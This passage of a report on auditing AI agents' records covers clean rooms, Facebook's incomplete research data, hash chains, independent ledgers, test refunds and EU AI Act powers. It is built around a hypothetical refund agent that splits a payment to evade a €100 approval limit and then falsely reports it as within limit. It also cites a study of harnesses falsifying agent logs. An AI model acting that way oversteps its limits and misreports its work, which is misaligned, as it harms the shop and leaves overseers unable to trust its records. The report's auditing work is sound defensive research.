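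The industry conceded much of this. AdExchanger quotes Matt Karasick of LiveRamp, who agreed that a clean room guarantees nothing by itself but said that proper use leaves an audit trail to prove that the parties enforced their policies. Karasick also objected to calling the process data sharing, because consumers' records don't have to change hands. Lauren Wetzel, chief executive of the clean room company InfoSum, argued that companies misuse the label and that a true clean room has its protections on by default. Jeffrey Chester of the Center for Digital Democracy, a consumer group that had urged the FTC to investigate, called clean rooms a tactic for convincing "uninformed regulators" that companies were protecting privacy.

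The FTC staff named no services, and current documentation shows both strict and permissive defaults. AWS is stricter than the staff described, because nobody can query a table until its owner has set a rule. But queries can then filter and match on every column unless the owner limits them. At Databricks, a party that runs someone else's notebook approves it automatically unless that party changes the setting. LiveRamp blocks personal data from results by default, but a customer can ask its representative to lift the block for a particular query.

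An auditor should therefore ask to see the settings rather than accept "we used a clean room" as evidence that the data were safe. Karasick's audit trail would help, although a log can show only that the service applied a rule, not that the rule was good. The companies can also reduce the risk by loading very little data. The refund join needs a few columns and no text, so Whitlow's message and the shop's password never have to enter the clean room.

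### Clean rooms and trusted research environments

The two settings developed for different users. The table compares typical arrangements.

| | Trusted research environment | Data clean room |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting | Researchers take training and sign agreements | Companies choose their partners, and the service checks account permissions |
| Purpose | The data holder, often with an ethics committee, judges whether the project is worthwhile | Any purpose the companies agree on, often advertising |
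| What the analyst sees | Usually individual rows, with direct identifiers removed | Usually only totals, though some rules allow lists |
| Output checks | Staff read each result before release | The service applies minimums automatically, or the parties approve the code in advance |
| Who sets the rules | The operator and the data holder | Each company, for its own table |

Weak vetting matters less in a clean room, because an analyst who never sees a row has less to leak. The borrowed logins at UK Biobank would have done much less damage if the platform had returned only totals. But automatic minimums can't fully replace a human check, because they don't catch differencing. A person reviewing code has to predict its output, so an audit should have staff review the results as well as setting minimums, as Microsoft and Anthropic did in their studies.

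The bigger difficulty is that clean rooms are designed for companies that both want the answer. The manufacturer and the retailer in AWS's example would both like to understand returns, so they have good reason to choose workable settings. In an audit, the developer and the shop might both prefer not to know about the 130 false reports, yet they would set the minimums, approve the code and read the log of the auditor's queries. Some of the settings also don't allow for an outside investigator. The retailer requires every query to include the other company's table, which works in AWS only if the person running the query owns a table, and an auditor usually wouldn't.

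An auditor could use the clean room first and then a trusted research environment. The clean room would count the mismatches, and the count might show that no further investigation was needed. Otherwise, a program approved by both companies could list the coded order numbers for the 130 false reports. The auditor would take that list into the trusted research environment and open those trajectories, along with a random sample of the others. Whitlow's order would be on the list, so the auditor could read its trajectory to learn why the agent split her refund.

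## How can auditors know that the records they see are complete and unaltered?

The controls in a secure setting protect the records from the auditor, but they don't stop the data holder from loading an incomplete set. If the developer left out Dana Whitlow's run, the auditor could search every trajectory on the isolated desktop and find no sign that one was missing.

Statistics offices have rarely had to worry about this, because they usually have no stake in what a researcher finds. A company under audit has a stake in the findings and often prepares the export itself. Its selection of records can mislead auditors even when it doesn't mean to. For example, OpenAI's first 285 transcripts of the Hugging Face attack left out many agents that hadn't taken part.

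Social media researchers have faced this problem for years, because the companies they study also supply their data. *Addressing social media platforms’ influence on academic research* compares these researchers with those who study tobacco, food and medicines, who also face industry bias but can often generate their own data.

### Half of Facebook's American users

Facebook gave Social Science One, a research consortium, a table of about ten trillion cells. The table covered every link that users had publicly shared at least 100 times since January 2017, with counts of views, clicks and shares by country, age, gender and political identity. In September 2021 Facebook admitted that the US figures left out the roughly half of its US users whose political leanings it couldn't detect. The US figures included only users who had engaged with political pages enough to make their leanings clear,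 according to the New York Times report reproduced in the Social Science Research Council's *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (2021).

Fabio Giglietto, a social media researcher at the University of Urbino, found the error by comparing the table with Facebook's public figures, according to Feinberg in The Independent. Facebook had published those figures only that August, in a transparency report, according to Engadget. By then researchers had used the table for about two years. Social Science One had shared it with at least 110 of them, according to a press report excerpted in Slashdot's *Facebook Admits It Sent Misinformation Researchers Flawed Data*. Facebook apologised by email and in a call with 47 people, according to ETCentric's *Facebook Apologizes for Providing Researchers Flawed Data* (2021).

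The data error affected some studies more than others. Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) repeated their own analysis with corrected data in *Addendum to: Research note*. Their estimate of the share of clicks in the table that went to fake news fell from 10% to 7%. Their main finding, that the table exaggerated fake news because it left out links with few public shares, still held, though the exaggeration fell from about four times to three.

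The error made Facebook look worse than it was, so it is unlikely to have been a cover-up. But if an accident could remove half the population from a table without the people using it noticing for two years, a company that wanted to remove 130 refunds could probably do so easily.

### Independence by permission

Seventeen outside researchers worked with Meta, Facebook's parent company, to study its platforms during the 2020 US election. Meta paid for the studies, but the outside researchers took no money from it and had the final say over design and interpretation. However, they did not have the raw data. Meta's employees ran the analyses on it, as CITAP's *The 2020 election on Facebook* explains.

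Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, observed the project for more than 500 hours. He told Hendrix in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (2023) that the work was trustworthy but shouldn't be a model for others, because the researchers had "independence by permission". In *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023), Meta said they had "full operational and intellectual independence". The two accounts differ mostly over data, because Meta let the researchers draw their own conclusions but controlled which data they could use.

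Former employees told Wagner that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything. Meta had refused one team's request for data on who follows whom. After a journal had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher said the team could have used a different kind of network data, which another team on the project had. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was reticence or a misunderstanding. An auditor can reduce this risk by asking the company at the start for a full inventory of its records, including those the auditor hasn't thought to request.

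Other researchers later questioned one of the experiments because Facebook had changed its news feed while the experiment was running. It ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020. In early November, Facebook introduced 63 emergency changes to the feed, which cut users' views of misinformation by at least 24%, according to the critics quoted in Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*. They argued that the study made the ordinary feed look better at stopping misinformation than it was. The original team replied that it had compared its results with the feed in use at the time, that the paper had acknowledged possible changes, and that its conclusions stood. Meta said it had been open about the changes, though Wagner recalled little discussion of them among the researchers.

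Complete records could mislead the refund agent's auditor in the same way. If the shop had temporarily required a manager's approval for every refund during the audited quarter, the trajectories would all be genuine, but the agent would look unusually careful. So the auditor also needs a dated history of changes to the model, its instructions and its permissions.

Two of the participants defend their independence in *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work* (González-Bailón and Lazer, 2025). They reject the charge that the project gave Meta control over how researchers coded variables, but agree that companies have too much power over access to data. *Reply to González-Bailón et al* supports the critics, arguing that findings are harder to replicate when academics rely on a platform's own classifiers and categories. Even people involved in the project warned against repeating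 its model, according to Times Higher Education's *Is Facebook election project a model for research on big tech?* (2023). The two sides therefore agree a fair amount about future studies, but they still dispute whether Meta's control affected these ones, and outsiders can't settle that without the raw data.

### Enforcement in the EU

The Digital Services Act gives vetted researchers access to non-public data and requires large platforms to let researchers use public data. The European Commission has begun to enforce the public-data requirement. On 24 October 2025, it issued preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok (Bellissens, 2025, *European Commission accuses Meta and TikTok*). It considered their procedures burdensome and the resulting data "partial or unreliable" (Politis, *Commission Warns Of Possible DSA Sanctions After Findings On Meta And TikTok*). Meta denied breaking the law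 (Slaughter and May, *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*). By then, the Commission had made such findings about researchers' access at four platforms.

X's case has gone furthest. The European Commission fined it €120 million in late 2025 for breaching the Digital Services Act (Lecourrier.vn, *L’UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l’amende prononcée fin 2025*, 2026). In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to improve transparency and researchers' access (European Commission, *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). X has six months to carry out the plan (Executive Digest, *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência*, 2026), so the results should be visible in early 2027. The US government is backing Elon Musk's court challenge to the fine (Law360, *US Backs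 Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*).

The other two companies have made commitments on different subjects. TikTok made binding commitments about advertising while the inquiry into its data access continued, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts TikTok’s commitments on advertising transparency under the Digital Services Act*. Meta's commitments of 30 November 2026 concern reports of illegal content and users' complaints, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*.

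Auditors benefit when a regulator treats partial data as a possible breach of the law, as the Commission has in the TikTok case it opened in February 2024. But such a case takes too long to help with an audit of last quarter's refunds, so auditors need checks they can carry out themselves.

### What "complete and tamper-proof" means

A company may simply assure the auditor that its logs are complete and tamper-proof. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) splits this assurance into separate claims. A log has integrity if nobody has changed its entries since the software wrote them, and it is complete if it has an entry for every event.

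In Zhao's invented example, a firm's agent emails documents to outsiders and keeps a log with a valid signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The log lists three emails with attachments, but the firm's mail gateway, which every outgoing email has to pass through, recorded four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that its log doesn't cover, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. The valid signature doesn't help auditors tell which of these happened.

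Zhao considers "tamper-proof" impossible to establish. At best, a company can make tampering evident to somebody who checks.

### Sequence numbers

The simplest check is to number the runs consecutively and look for gaps. If runs 48,212 and 48,214 are in the export but 48,213 isn't, the auditor can ask what happened to it. The software should also number the steps within each run and record the total at the end. Deleting the €50 payment from Whitlow's run would then leave a gap in the numbering between the €90 payment and the closing report.

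Checking for gaps in the run numbers catches careless deletions and faulty exports. It misses runs that never received a number and deletions where someone renumbered everything that followed. It also misses deletions from the end of the series, unless the auditor knows what the last number should be. Renumbering is harder to hide if outsiders already have the numbers. For example, the shop could print the run number in its confirmation email so that Whitlow would have a copy.

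Gaps in the numbering can also occur without tampering, because databases sometimes use up a number when an operation fails. An auditor should expect a few gaps and ask for the log of the errors that caused them.

### Fingerprints lodged before the audit

A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single character of the file produces a different code. To protect a whole log, the software can link the codes in a chain:

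*h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁, *f*ₙ)

Here *f*ₙ is the fingerprint of entry *n*, H is the fingerprint function, and *h*ₙ is the chain's value after that entry. Because each value depends on the one before, changing or deleting an entry alters every later value.

A company that holds the only copy of the chain can still change a record and recalculate all the values, so it has to deposit the latest value with someone else, for example every night. The value contains no readable customer information, so it is safe to share. If somebody later replaced "issued within limit" in the agent's closing report with a more accurate statement, or removed Whitlow's run after she complained, the chain would no longer match the value deposited on the night of her refund.

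Anything false or missing before that night would go undetected. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Hearsay* with a coding agent called aider. They made its harness record falsely while keeping a fingerprint chain. The harness is the software that runs the agent and writes its record. The chain verified in all 28 runs, including 14 in which the harness left out the model's reply and 14 in which it added a sentence the model had never produced.

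Still, lodging fingerprints early helps with the refund agent's reasoning text, which the bank and the customer never see. On the night of Whitlow's refund, the developer had no particular reason to alter one sentence among thousands. By the time an auditor asked about it, someone else would already hold the fingerprint.

An incomplete file can also have a correct fingerprint. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a register of 3,413 web addresses whose operator had to exclude 82 because it might have read only part of each page. For 74 of them, the software had stopped exactly at its limit of 8,388,608 bytes. A long trajectory cut off in this way could lose its closing report and still have a valid fingerprint. Ghanem and Al-Bander want every important record to carry a statement of whether the software finished reading, which population the record came from, and what was excluded and why.

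Once de-identification replaces Whitlow's name with a code, her record no longer matches its fingerprint, so the operator has to check the originals before preparing the auditor's version. If the company has had to erase her data at her request, it can keep the entry's fingerprint and a note of the reason, and the chain will still verify.

### A record the agent doesn't write

The mail gateway in Zhao's example could expose the missing entry because the agent didn't control it. For refunds, the bank's payment records can serve the same purpose. The auditor compares them with the trajectories, looking for payments without a run and runs without a payment. The clean room join used the shop's ledger for this comparison, but the bank's records are safer if the shop is also under audit.

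The bank's records would cover only actions that moved money. If the agent wrongly refused 500 refunds and someone deleted the records of those runs, the totals would still agree. The bank also has no record of the agent's reasoning.

Dai and colleagues tested a fuller second record on coding agents. Their ledger, which the harness could not write to, logged everything that passed between the harness and the model, as well as the processes and file changes on the computer. They then made one alteration to each copy of the agents' records and compared the copies with the ledger. In the strictest test, where they fixed the comparison rules before the runs began, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations, and the check for invented or changed text raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

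Reading the records carefully was much less effective. On an earlier set of records, one AI reader noticed 49% of the altered records and wrongly doubted 5% of the unaltered ones. Groups of three human readers, deciding by majority, noticed 37% and wrongly doubted 10%. Another AI reader noticed 85% but also wrongly doubted 42% of the unaltered records.

The ledger also revealed a fault that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several at once, the harness rejected them and saved neither the model's message nor the rejection. This or a similar rejection affected 19 of 28 runs, yet the records still looked orderly. If a refund agent first tried to send three payments at once, such a harness would discard what might be the best evidence of the agent's intentions.

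A second record can also be wrong. In another experiment, the harness changed a failed software test to a pass before the model saw the result, so the ledger's log of model traffic also contained the false result. Only the computer's own log of the process revealed the change, and it did so in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide. Similarly, the refund agent's payment tool might report a successful refund when the transfer had failed. The agent's report would then be false even though the agent hadn't lied, and the auditor would need the bank's records to discover the failed transfer.

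The study's coding tasks took at most seven minutes, so the detection rates may not carry over to a shop. The study also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it, so companies would have to add one.

Auditors would also have to choose carefully who writes the ledger. As a further check, Dai and colleagues retrieved the model provider's copies of 708 calls, and every one matched the ledger exactly. This check works well when the provider is a separate company, but in an audit of the developer that supplies the model, the provider's copies come from the company under audit.

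### Test refunds

An auditor can also create some of the records. Before the audit, the auditor places orders under ordinary-looking names, asks the agent for refunds and keeps a private note of what happened. Once the company has supplied its data, the auditor looks for those runs.

If runs have gone missing at random, the chance that at least one test is among them follows the same formula as the chance of finding a rare breach in a random sample. With only five tests, the auditor would have a 97% chance of noticing that an export had lost half its customers, as Facebook's table had. With 30 tests, the chance would be 96% if 10% of runs were missing, but only 26% if 1% were missing. Reaching 95% when 1% are missing would take about 300 tests.

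However, someone who deletes records deliberately may remove only the runs with false reports, which would leave every test that the agent handled properly in place. Some tests should therefore invite the misconduct, for instance with claims above €100. If the agent splits the payment in ten of these tests, someone who deleted half of all split refunds without recognising the tests would leave all ten in place only about once in a thousand times. But if the agent splits only one in ten such refunds, the auditor has to make about 100 claims to get those ten.

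The tests also have to stay secret, because a company that recognised them could keep those runs and delete others. The auditor should vary the names, products and dates, and lodge a fingerprint of the test list with a third party so that the company can't accuse the auditor of inventing a missing run. A false story about a cracked wheel could itself be fraud, so the auditor needs either the shop's consent or a genuine reason to return the goods. Getting the shop's consent is realistic when the developer alone is being audited.

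An auditor who arrives in October can't use test refunds to check July's records, so regular audits would need tests throughout the year.

### Which check catches which omission

The table assumes that the company lodges fingerprints every night and that the auditor can get the bank's records.

| What happens to the records | Sequence numbers | Fingerprints | Bank's records | Test refunds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
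| Someone deletes Whitlow's run a week later | Catch it, unless someone renumbers the rest | Catch it | Catch it, because two payments have no run | Miss it, unless a test run disappears too |
| The software never saves some runs | Miss it if it numbers runs on saving | Miss it | Catch runs that paid money | Probably catch it if the fault is common |
| The export covers only half the customers | Catch it if all customers share one series | Catch it if the chain covers everyone | Catch it | Catch it with a handful of tests |
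| Someone rewrites a closing report weeks later | Miss it | Catch it | Miss it | Miss it, because customers never see that report |
| The agent wrongly refuses a refund, and the run disappears before nightfall | Catch it if the run had a number | Miss it | Miss it | Catch it if a test gets the same treatment |

An auditor would ideally use all of these methods. If the budget allows only two, nightly fingerprints and the bank's records complement each other best, since fingerprints reveal later changes to what the agent wrote and the bank's records show what it paid. Companies have to start lodging fingerprints before anyone knows there will be an audit, so somebody would have to require them to do so.

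### What the auditor can conclude

Even a careful auditor can't prove much from the company's own records. Zhao shows why with two imagined histories that differ only in that the second includes an improper refund, which the company left out of its log, while every refund in the first was proper. The log for the quarter is identical in both, so an auditor who reads only the log can't tell them apart. Signatures and lodged fingerprints don't change this, because they cover only the entries the company chose to write.

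Proving a breach is easier. The claim "the agent never refunds more than €100 on an order without approval" is false if the bank's records show a €140 refund to Whitlow for one order and a complete list of managers' approvals has none for it, even if other records are missing. But if the shop had lost its approvals for that afternoon, the auditor couldn't call the refund a breach, because a manager might have approved it.

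Zhao therefore wants auditors and companies to agree, before anyone opens a record, on the exact policy and its version, the actions and dates it covers, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The auditor can find that the records support the claim, contradict it or leave it undecidable. If the claim is undecidable, the auditor names the record that would have settled it.

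The argument depends on the strong assumptions that the company may omit actions but never invents them, and that the independent writer is always accurate. But Dai and colleagues' harness invented sentences quite easily, and a bank can make mistakes. Zhao's cases are also teaching examples, and nobody has yet tested the method on real audits.

The three verdicts would still help auditors report more honestly. If the bank's records match every payment and the auditor finds all 300 ordinary test refunds, the auditor can report with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of similar runs have gone missing at random. The bank never sees refunds the agent refused, so for those the verdict on completeness may have to be "undecidable", and the report should name the shop's incoming complaint emails as the record that could have settled it.

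## Who should run the secure setting?

The operator of a secure setting gives auditors their accounts, records which trajectories they open, and decides what they can take out. If the AI developer ran the setting in the refund audit, it could watch the auditor's searches and withhold the agent's remark about splitting the payment. An outside operator would have less reason to do either, but it might know little about AI or have weaker security.

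### Five candidates

The table compares five kinds of operator. The ratings are rough judgements, and a well-funded university could easily do better than a neglected public service. "Legal authority" here means the power to make a company supply its records.

| Operator | Independence | Security | Technical skill | Legal authority | Cost | Auditor's freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
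| AI company | Low | High, with no new copy | Very high | Not needed for its own records, but customers' data may need permission | Low, since the systems exist | Whatever the contract allows |
| Regulator or government AI institute | High, apart from political pressure | Potentially high | Good but thinly spread | Highest | High, usually for taxpayers | Often limited by official secrecy |
| Public data service | High | High, with long experience | Strong in statistics, weaker in AI | Little over companies | Moderate | High once results pass the privacy check |
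| Nonprofit or university | Depends on its funders | Varies | Varies | None | Moderate | High |
| Cloud provider | Low if it invests in AI developers | High | Strong in computing, weak in auditing | None | Rises with use | Set by whoever hires it |

An AI company can start soonest, because it already has the records, the computers and the staff who understand them. OpenAI's on-site arrangement with its four assessors is a precedent. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, consider leaks by outside evaluators unlikely. They suggest borrowing safeguards from other industries, such as accounts that expire automatically and on-site rooms for reading documents. They warn that hosting evaluators takes staff time, and recommend appointing one person to handle evaluators' requests. These measures would make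 a company more comfortable with auditors, but they wouldn't stop it from reading the auditors' searches.

Regulators run test facilities for food, medical devices and car emissions (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026, in the proposal *Frontier AI Auditing*). A regulator could also compel a company to cooperate. But if the same regulator ran the setting and decided on fines, the company's staff would probably tell auditors as little as possible. Regulators are also short of staff. The EU unit responsible for the most advanced models had 36 people just before its enforcement powers began in August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

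France's public secure data access centre, CASD, hosts confidential records from the statistics office, the tax authority and other bodies. Researchers connect through a small locked-down terminal that reads their fingerprints, and they need permission to take results out. CASD has little stake in what most of them find. But it would have to learn a lot about AI agents to host their records, and a developer could refuse to deposit any there.

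The University of Michigan's data archive, ICPSR, is the closest precedent for a university host. It holds data from Meta's studies of the 2020 US election, and researchers outside the original project can apply to check the findings in its virtual enclave. But Meta has helped to fund the archive. Meta also prepared the data, and a university host may not know what the company left out, even if it admits researchers fairly.

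UK Biobank's research platform runs on DNAnexus software and Amazon's cloud. Having experienced suppliers didn't make up for UK Biobank's missing output checks. A cloud provider may also have a stake in the company under audit, as Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI. An auditor could reasonably rent Amazon's computers to examine Anthropic's agents, but Amazon shouldn't decide which findings to release.

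### How much access should the operator provide?

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have "deep, secure access" to private information, including computing accounts, incident reports, meeting notes and interviews with staff. How much access auditors need depends on how certain they have to be. The proposal sets out four AI Assurance Levels, with cost estimates that it describes as loose and very uncertain.

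| Level | Main evidence | What could still go undetected | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few weeks of testing, with heavy reliance on the company's statements | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2 | Months of gathering evidence directly | Long-running concealment, or problems outside the sample | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Continuous access over several years, with everything in scope by default | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
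| 4 | Several audit teams, inspections at short notice and tamper-evident logs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

The proposal recommends level 1 as a minimum for all frontier developers, and level 2 soon for the most advanced. It considers level 3 very difficult now and level 4 infeasible. The refund audit falls between levels 2 and 3 because the auditor would read the trajectories directly, but would also need some assurance that nobody had removed the embarrassing ones.

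The Frontier Model Forum, the AI developers' industry body, is more cautious. It says assessors should get "only the minimum information necessary" and should first prove that they can protect it. Developers would guard training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) especially closely. The forum's report covers tests of dangerous capabilities rather than wider auditing, so it doesn't directly reject the four levels. But under its approach, developers choose when to involve assessors and how deeply, which would be a poor rule for an audit of a developer's own conduct.

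Both sides could accept a minimum set of records if a neutral party set it. A developer might wrongly dismiss the refund agent's reasoning text as unnecessary. The auditor should therefore have a broad right to request records but open them in stages. The operator should quickly settle disputes about the next stage. Brundage and colleagues propose independent mediation for such disputes. If a company refuses access without a good reason, they want auditors to draw an "adverse inference", meaning they assume the missing evidence would have counted against the company.

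Financial auditors already do something similar. An auditor could fairly draw an adverse inference if a developer refused, without giving a reason, to release the reasoning text for the 130 false reports, but not if a court had forbidden the release or a customer had lawfully deleted the data. The auditor should state which of these happened.

### A central copy or records in place?

An operator could collect records from every developer and store them together, as CASD does with government data. Auditors could then compare refund agents built on different models, which would particularly help them study problems that affect the whole industry. A company also couldn't alter its records after depositing them or end an audit by switching off a server.

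However, a thief would need to break into only one place. The size of the records wouldn't be much of an obstacle, since ten million coding-agent runs of 300,000 tokens each come to about 12 terabytes of text, which fits on one large hard drive.

A simple calculation shows why even a very secure host adds risk. Suppose *n* companies each have a chance *q* of losing their records to thieves in a given year. They all send copies to a central host, which has a chance *c* of losing everything. The expected number of company datasets stolen in that year, counting both copies, is

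*nq* + *nc*

With five companies, *q* at 2% and *c* at 1%, the companies' own systems account for 0.10 expected thefts and the host adds 0.05. Copying the records raises expected thefts by half because the companies keep their originals, even though the host is half as likely to be broken into as any one company. A single break-in at the host could also expose all five companies' records. And *c* would probably rise as the collection grew, since more people would want to steal it.

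A central host wouldn't solve the problem of missing records. Nightly fingerprints can already reveal later tampering, which removes one of the best arguments for copying everything to a central host.

Leaving the records with the company avoids creating an extra target for attackers, but the company could then watch the auditor's work, and slow down a search or cut off access after an awkward question. Contracts can forbid this, but the auditor may not be able to tell whether the company is complying.

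### Outside control over records that stay put

One compromise is to leave the original records with the company and let an outside operator control how auditors use them. OpenSAFELY already works roughly like this with the companies that store GPs' records. Those companies have little reason to interfere with a study of asthma, but an AI company may have reason to interfere with an audit of its own agents, so an audit would need a clearer division of tasks between the company and the operator.

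| Task | Who should do it |
|---|---|
| Keep the original records | Developer and shop |
| Hold the nightly fingerprints | Operator |
| Create auditors' accounts | Operator, for people a public authority has vetted |
| Run code and the AI model that reviews records | Operator |
| Log what auditors open | Operator, which shows the company nothing until the audit ends |
| Release results | Operator's checkers |
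| Compel access | Regulator or court |

Brundage and colleagues propose something close to this arrangement but don't say who would run it. They suggest that auditors could use monitored devices or work at the company's offices, and they also want to stop the company from observing its auditors' tests. Both are possible only if someone other than the company does the monitoring.

The EU has accepted part of this reasoning. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission make a developer switch off logging of the Commission's access to a model. That keeps an evaluation confidential, but without any log, nobody could trace a borrowed password or a copied file. A log kept by an outside operator would avoid that problem.

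The weak point is that the company still owns the computers, so one of its administrators might copy the auditor's searches without the operator noticing. A secure enclave would make this harder. It is a protected part of a chip that hides data even from the computer's owner and can prove which program it is running. According to Brundage and colleagues, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tested such a setup with software from the nonprofit OpenMined, though only on small systems that weren't in commercial use. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues write that enclaves still require all parties to be online at the same time, and that privacy tools of this kind need to become more efficient before companies can rely on them at scale.

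Until then, a temporary copy may be the best compromise. The company would load the audit's records onto rented machines that only the operator controlled, and the operator would erase the records once the audit and any appeals had finished. The 600,000 refund records take up roughly eight gigabytes, so loading them would be quick. Records could still be stolen during the audit, but the thief would get one audit's records instead of the whole industry's.

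A public data service or an independent nonprofit seems the best choice to run the secure setting. Either could rent machines from a cloud provider and hire people who understand agents, which is easier than making a developer impartial about its own audit. The regulator would provide legal authority and receive confidential evidence, but wouldn't make daily decisions about what auditors could open. This is a judgement based on precedents, because nobody appears to have run this full arrangement on agents' records. For a small voluntary audit, a company's own office may be good enough.

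### Who is responsible for the personal data?

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor acts on the controller's instructions. The shop would normally be the controller for the refund agent's records, and the developer its processor. If the developer gave an auditor access to the records without the shop's instructions, it would become responsible as a controller.

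The operator's legal role depends on how independent it is. A cloud company that only stores the shop's files is a processor and generally has to delete them when the shop asks. An operator that can refuse the request and decides who reads the records looks much more like a controller. It would have to justify its own use of the data, report breaches, and tell Dana Whitlow what it held about her if she asked. A small nonprofit might find these duties hard to manage.

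The operator also needs a lawful reason to use the data. Companies often rely on their "legitimate interests", which might cover payment amounts and order numbers. But Whitlow's message describes a recent birth in hospital, and the GDPR sets extra conditions for using health data. Asking 600,000 customers for consent would be impractical, and those who refused might differ from the rest. The rules for research and statistics could help with counting breaches, but they are less suited to investigating one false report. A law that required certain audits and specified the safeguards would give the operator a much firmer legal basis.

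The developer's contracts are a separate obstacle. Business customers usually allow a developer to use their data to provide the service and meet legal duties, but not to satisfy any auditor's request. A developer serving thousands of shops could add a standard clause permitting audits by an approved operator, but large customers might negotiate exemptions. If those customers ran half of all refund agents, the audit would have a gap as large as the one in Facebook's table. The auditor should at least learn how many runs each exemption removed.

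### Will the records still exist?

The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs will apply only to high-risk systems, starting in December 2027. datenschutz notizen's *AI Logging under the EU AI Act* calls it a "legal baseline" for companies deciding how long to keep logs. But the European Commission's *Article 26*, which sets the rule for businesses that deploy these systems, lets other laws, particularly data protection law, override the minimum. The refund agent probably isn't high-risk, so the shop and the developer would need another justification for keeping its records.

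A six-month retention period can be too short even where the rule applies. Suppose the rule covered the refund agent, and an auditor applied on 1 October to examine its records from July to September. If approval took 80 working days, as it can under the Digital Services Act, the auditor would get access in late January. By then the company could have lawfully deleted the records from the first three weeks of July.

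The developer's copy may disappear much sooner. OpenAI has usually deleted most API traffic after 30 days. The shop may have its own record of the conversation and the payments, but developers often don't give business customers the full reasoning text. Auditors who arrived in October could then find Whitlow's complaint and both payments, but the only evidence of what the agent knew could have been deleted in August.

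Keeping everything for longer would reduce this problem but increase the harm from a theft. A better rule might be to keep a random sample for a year, along with every run that a monitor flagged or a customer complained about. The software should decide whether to include each run in the sample when the run ends, so that nobody can choose the sample later with an audit in mind. The company would also have to keep fingerprints of the deleted runs, so auditors could check that the sample hadn't changed since it was chosen.

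### What can EU authorities demand?

The EU AI Act grants several powers to obtain information, and the one that applies depends on who made the agent and what it does. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces many of the Act's rules, has the strongest of these powers.

| Power | What an authority can do | Would it cover the refund agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 91 and 92 | Request documents and information about a general-purpose model, evaluate it and appoint experts | The underlying model, but not directly the shop's use of it |
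| Article 75a | Inspect premises, copy records, order a company to keep data and appoint auditors | Only if the developer also provides the finished agent, or the agent belongs to a very large platform or search engine |
| Article 21 | Obtain the automatic logs of a high-risk system | Probably not, because handling shop refunds isn't a listed high-risk use |

For general-purpose models, the European Commission's *Article 91* lets the Commission first ask for documents and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself if that information isn't enough, or if the office is investigating a risk to the EU as a whole. The office can ask for access through the developer's API or by other means, including source code. Stan reports that developers that don't comply risk fines of up to 3% of their worldwide turnover.

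Under the implementing regulation of July 2026, the Commission can ask for a model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that runs it. It can also request "all levels of access granted to employees", which is very close to what Sam Altman promised outside evaluators and what critics said OpenAI's pilot lacked. However, the regulation ties access to the aims of each evaluation, and that access is to the model. Reading a shop's old refund trajectories might therefore need a separate request for information, and the Commission would have to explain why it needed them to assess the developer's compliance.

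The Commission can choose its outside experts from a standing list or appoint members of its scientific panel directly. When judging experts' independence, it must consider shared owners, staff and resources, and any contracts with AI providers in at least the previous 12 months. METR and Apollo Research would have to disclose a lot under this rule, though past work wouldn't automatically exclude them. A developer can object to an expert, but the Commission decides. The experts must keep what they see confidential, so they would presumably need the Commission's agreement to publish their own report.

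The new Article 75a, from the EU's Digital Omnibus, is more relevant to agents' records. It covers AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine, with some exceptions. An agent inside ChatGPT would probably qualify on the first ground, and perhaps on the second. If a shop built its own agent on another company's model, a national authority would normally be responsible instead.

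AI Office officials can inspect records remotely or enter a company's premises in the EU. They can copy data, question staff and record the answers. They can also order a company to keep the documents they need, which would help when retention periods are short but wouldn't recover anything already deleted. A company that defies a formal request or inspection faces penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. For a company with annual turnover of €10 billion, that is up to about €1.4 million a day.

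With these powers, the AI Office could break a deadlock that would end a voluntary audit. But it may use the information only to enforce the AI Act. The refund agent's false report might mislead the shop or breach a contract without breaking any rule in the Act, in which case the AI Office couldn't use Article 75a to investigate it. When the AI Office does find a violation, it publishes a decision that names the company and gives the main findings. It has to take account of confidential information, so the public might learn that the company broke the law without seeing much of the evidence.

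Article 21 will be simpler to use. On a reasoned request, the provider of a high-risk system will have to give the authority any automatic logs under its control. This duty starts on the same dates as the logging rules. Because the duty covers only logs the provider controls, an authority might have to go to both the developer and the business that sold the finished system. The developer might hold the reasoning text while the seller holds only payment logs.

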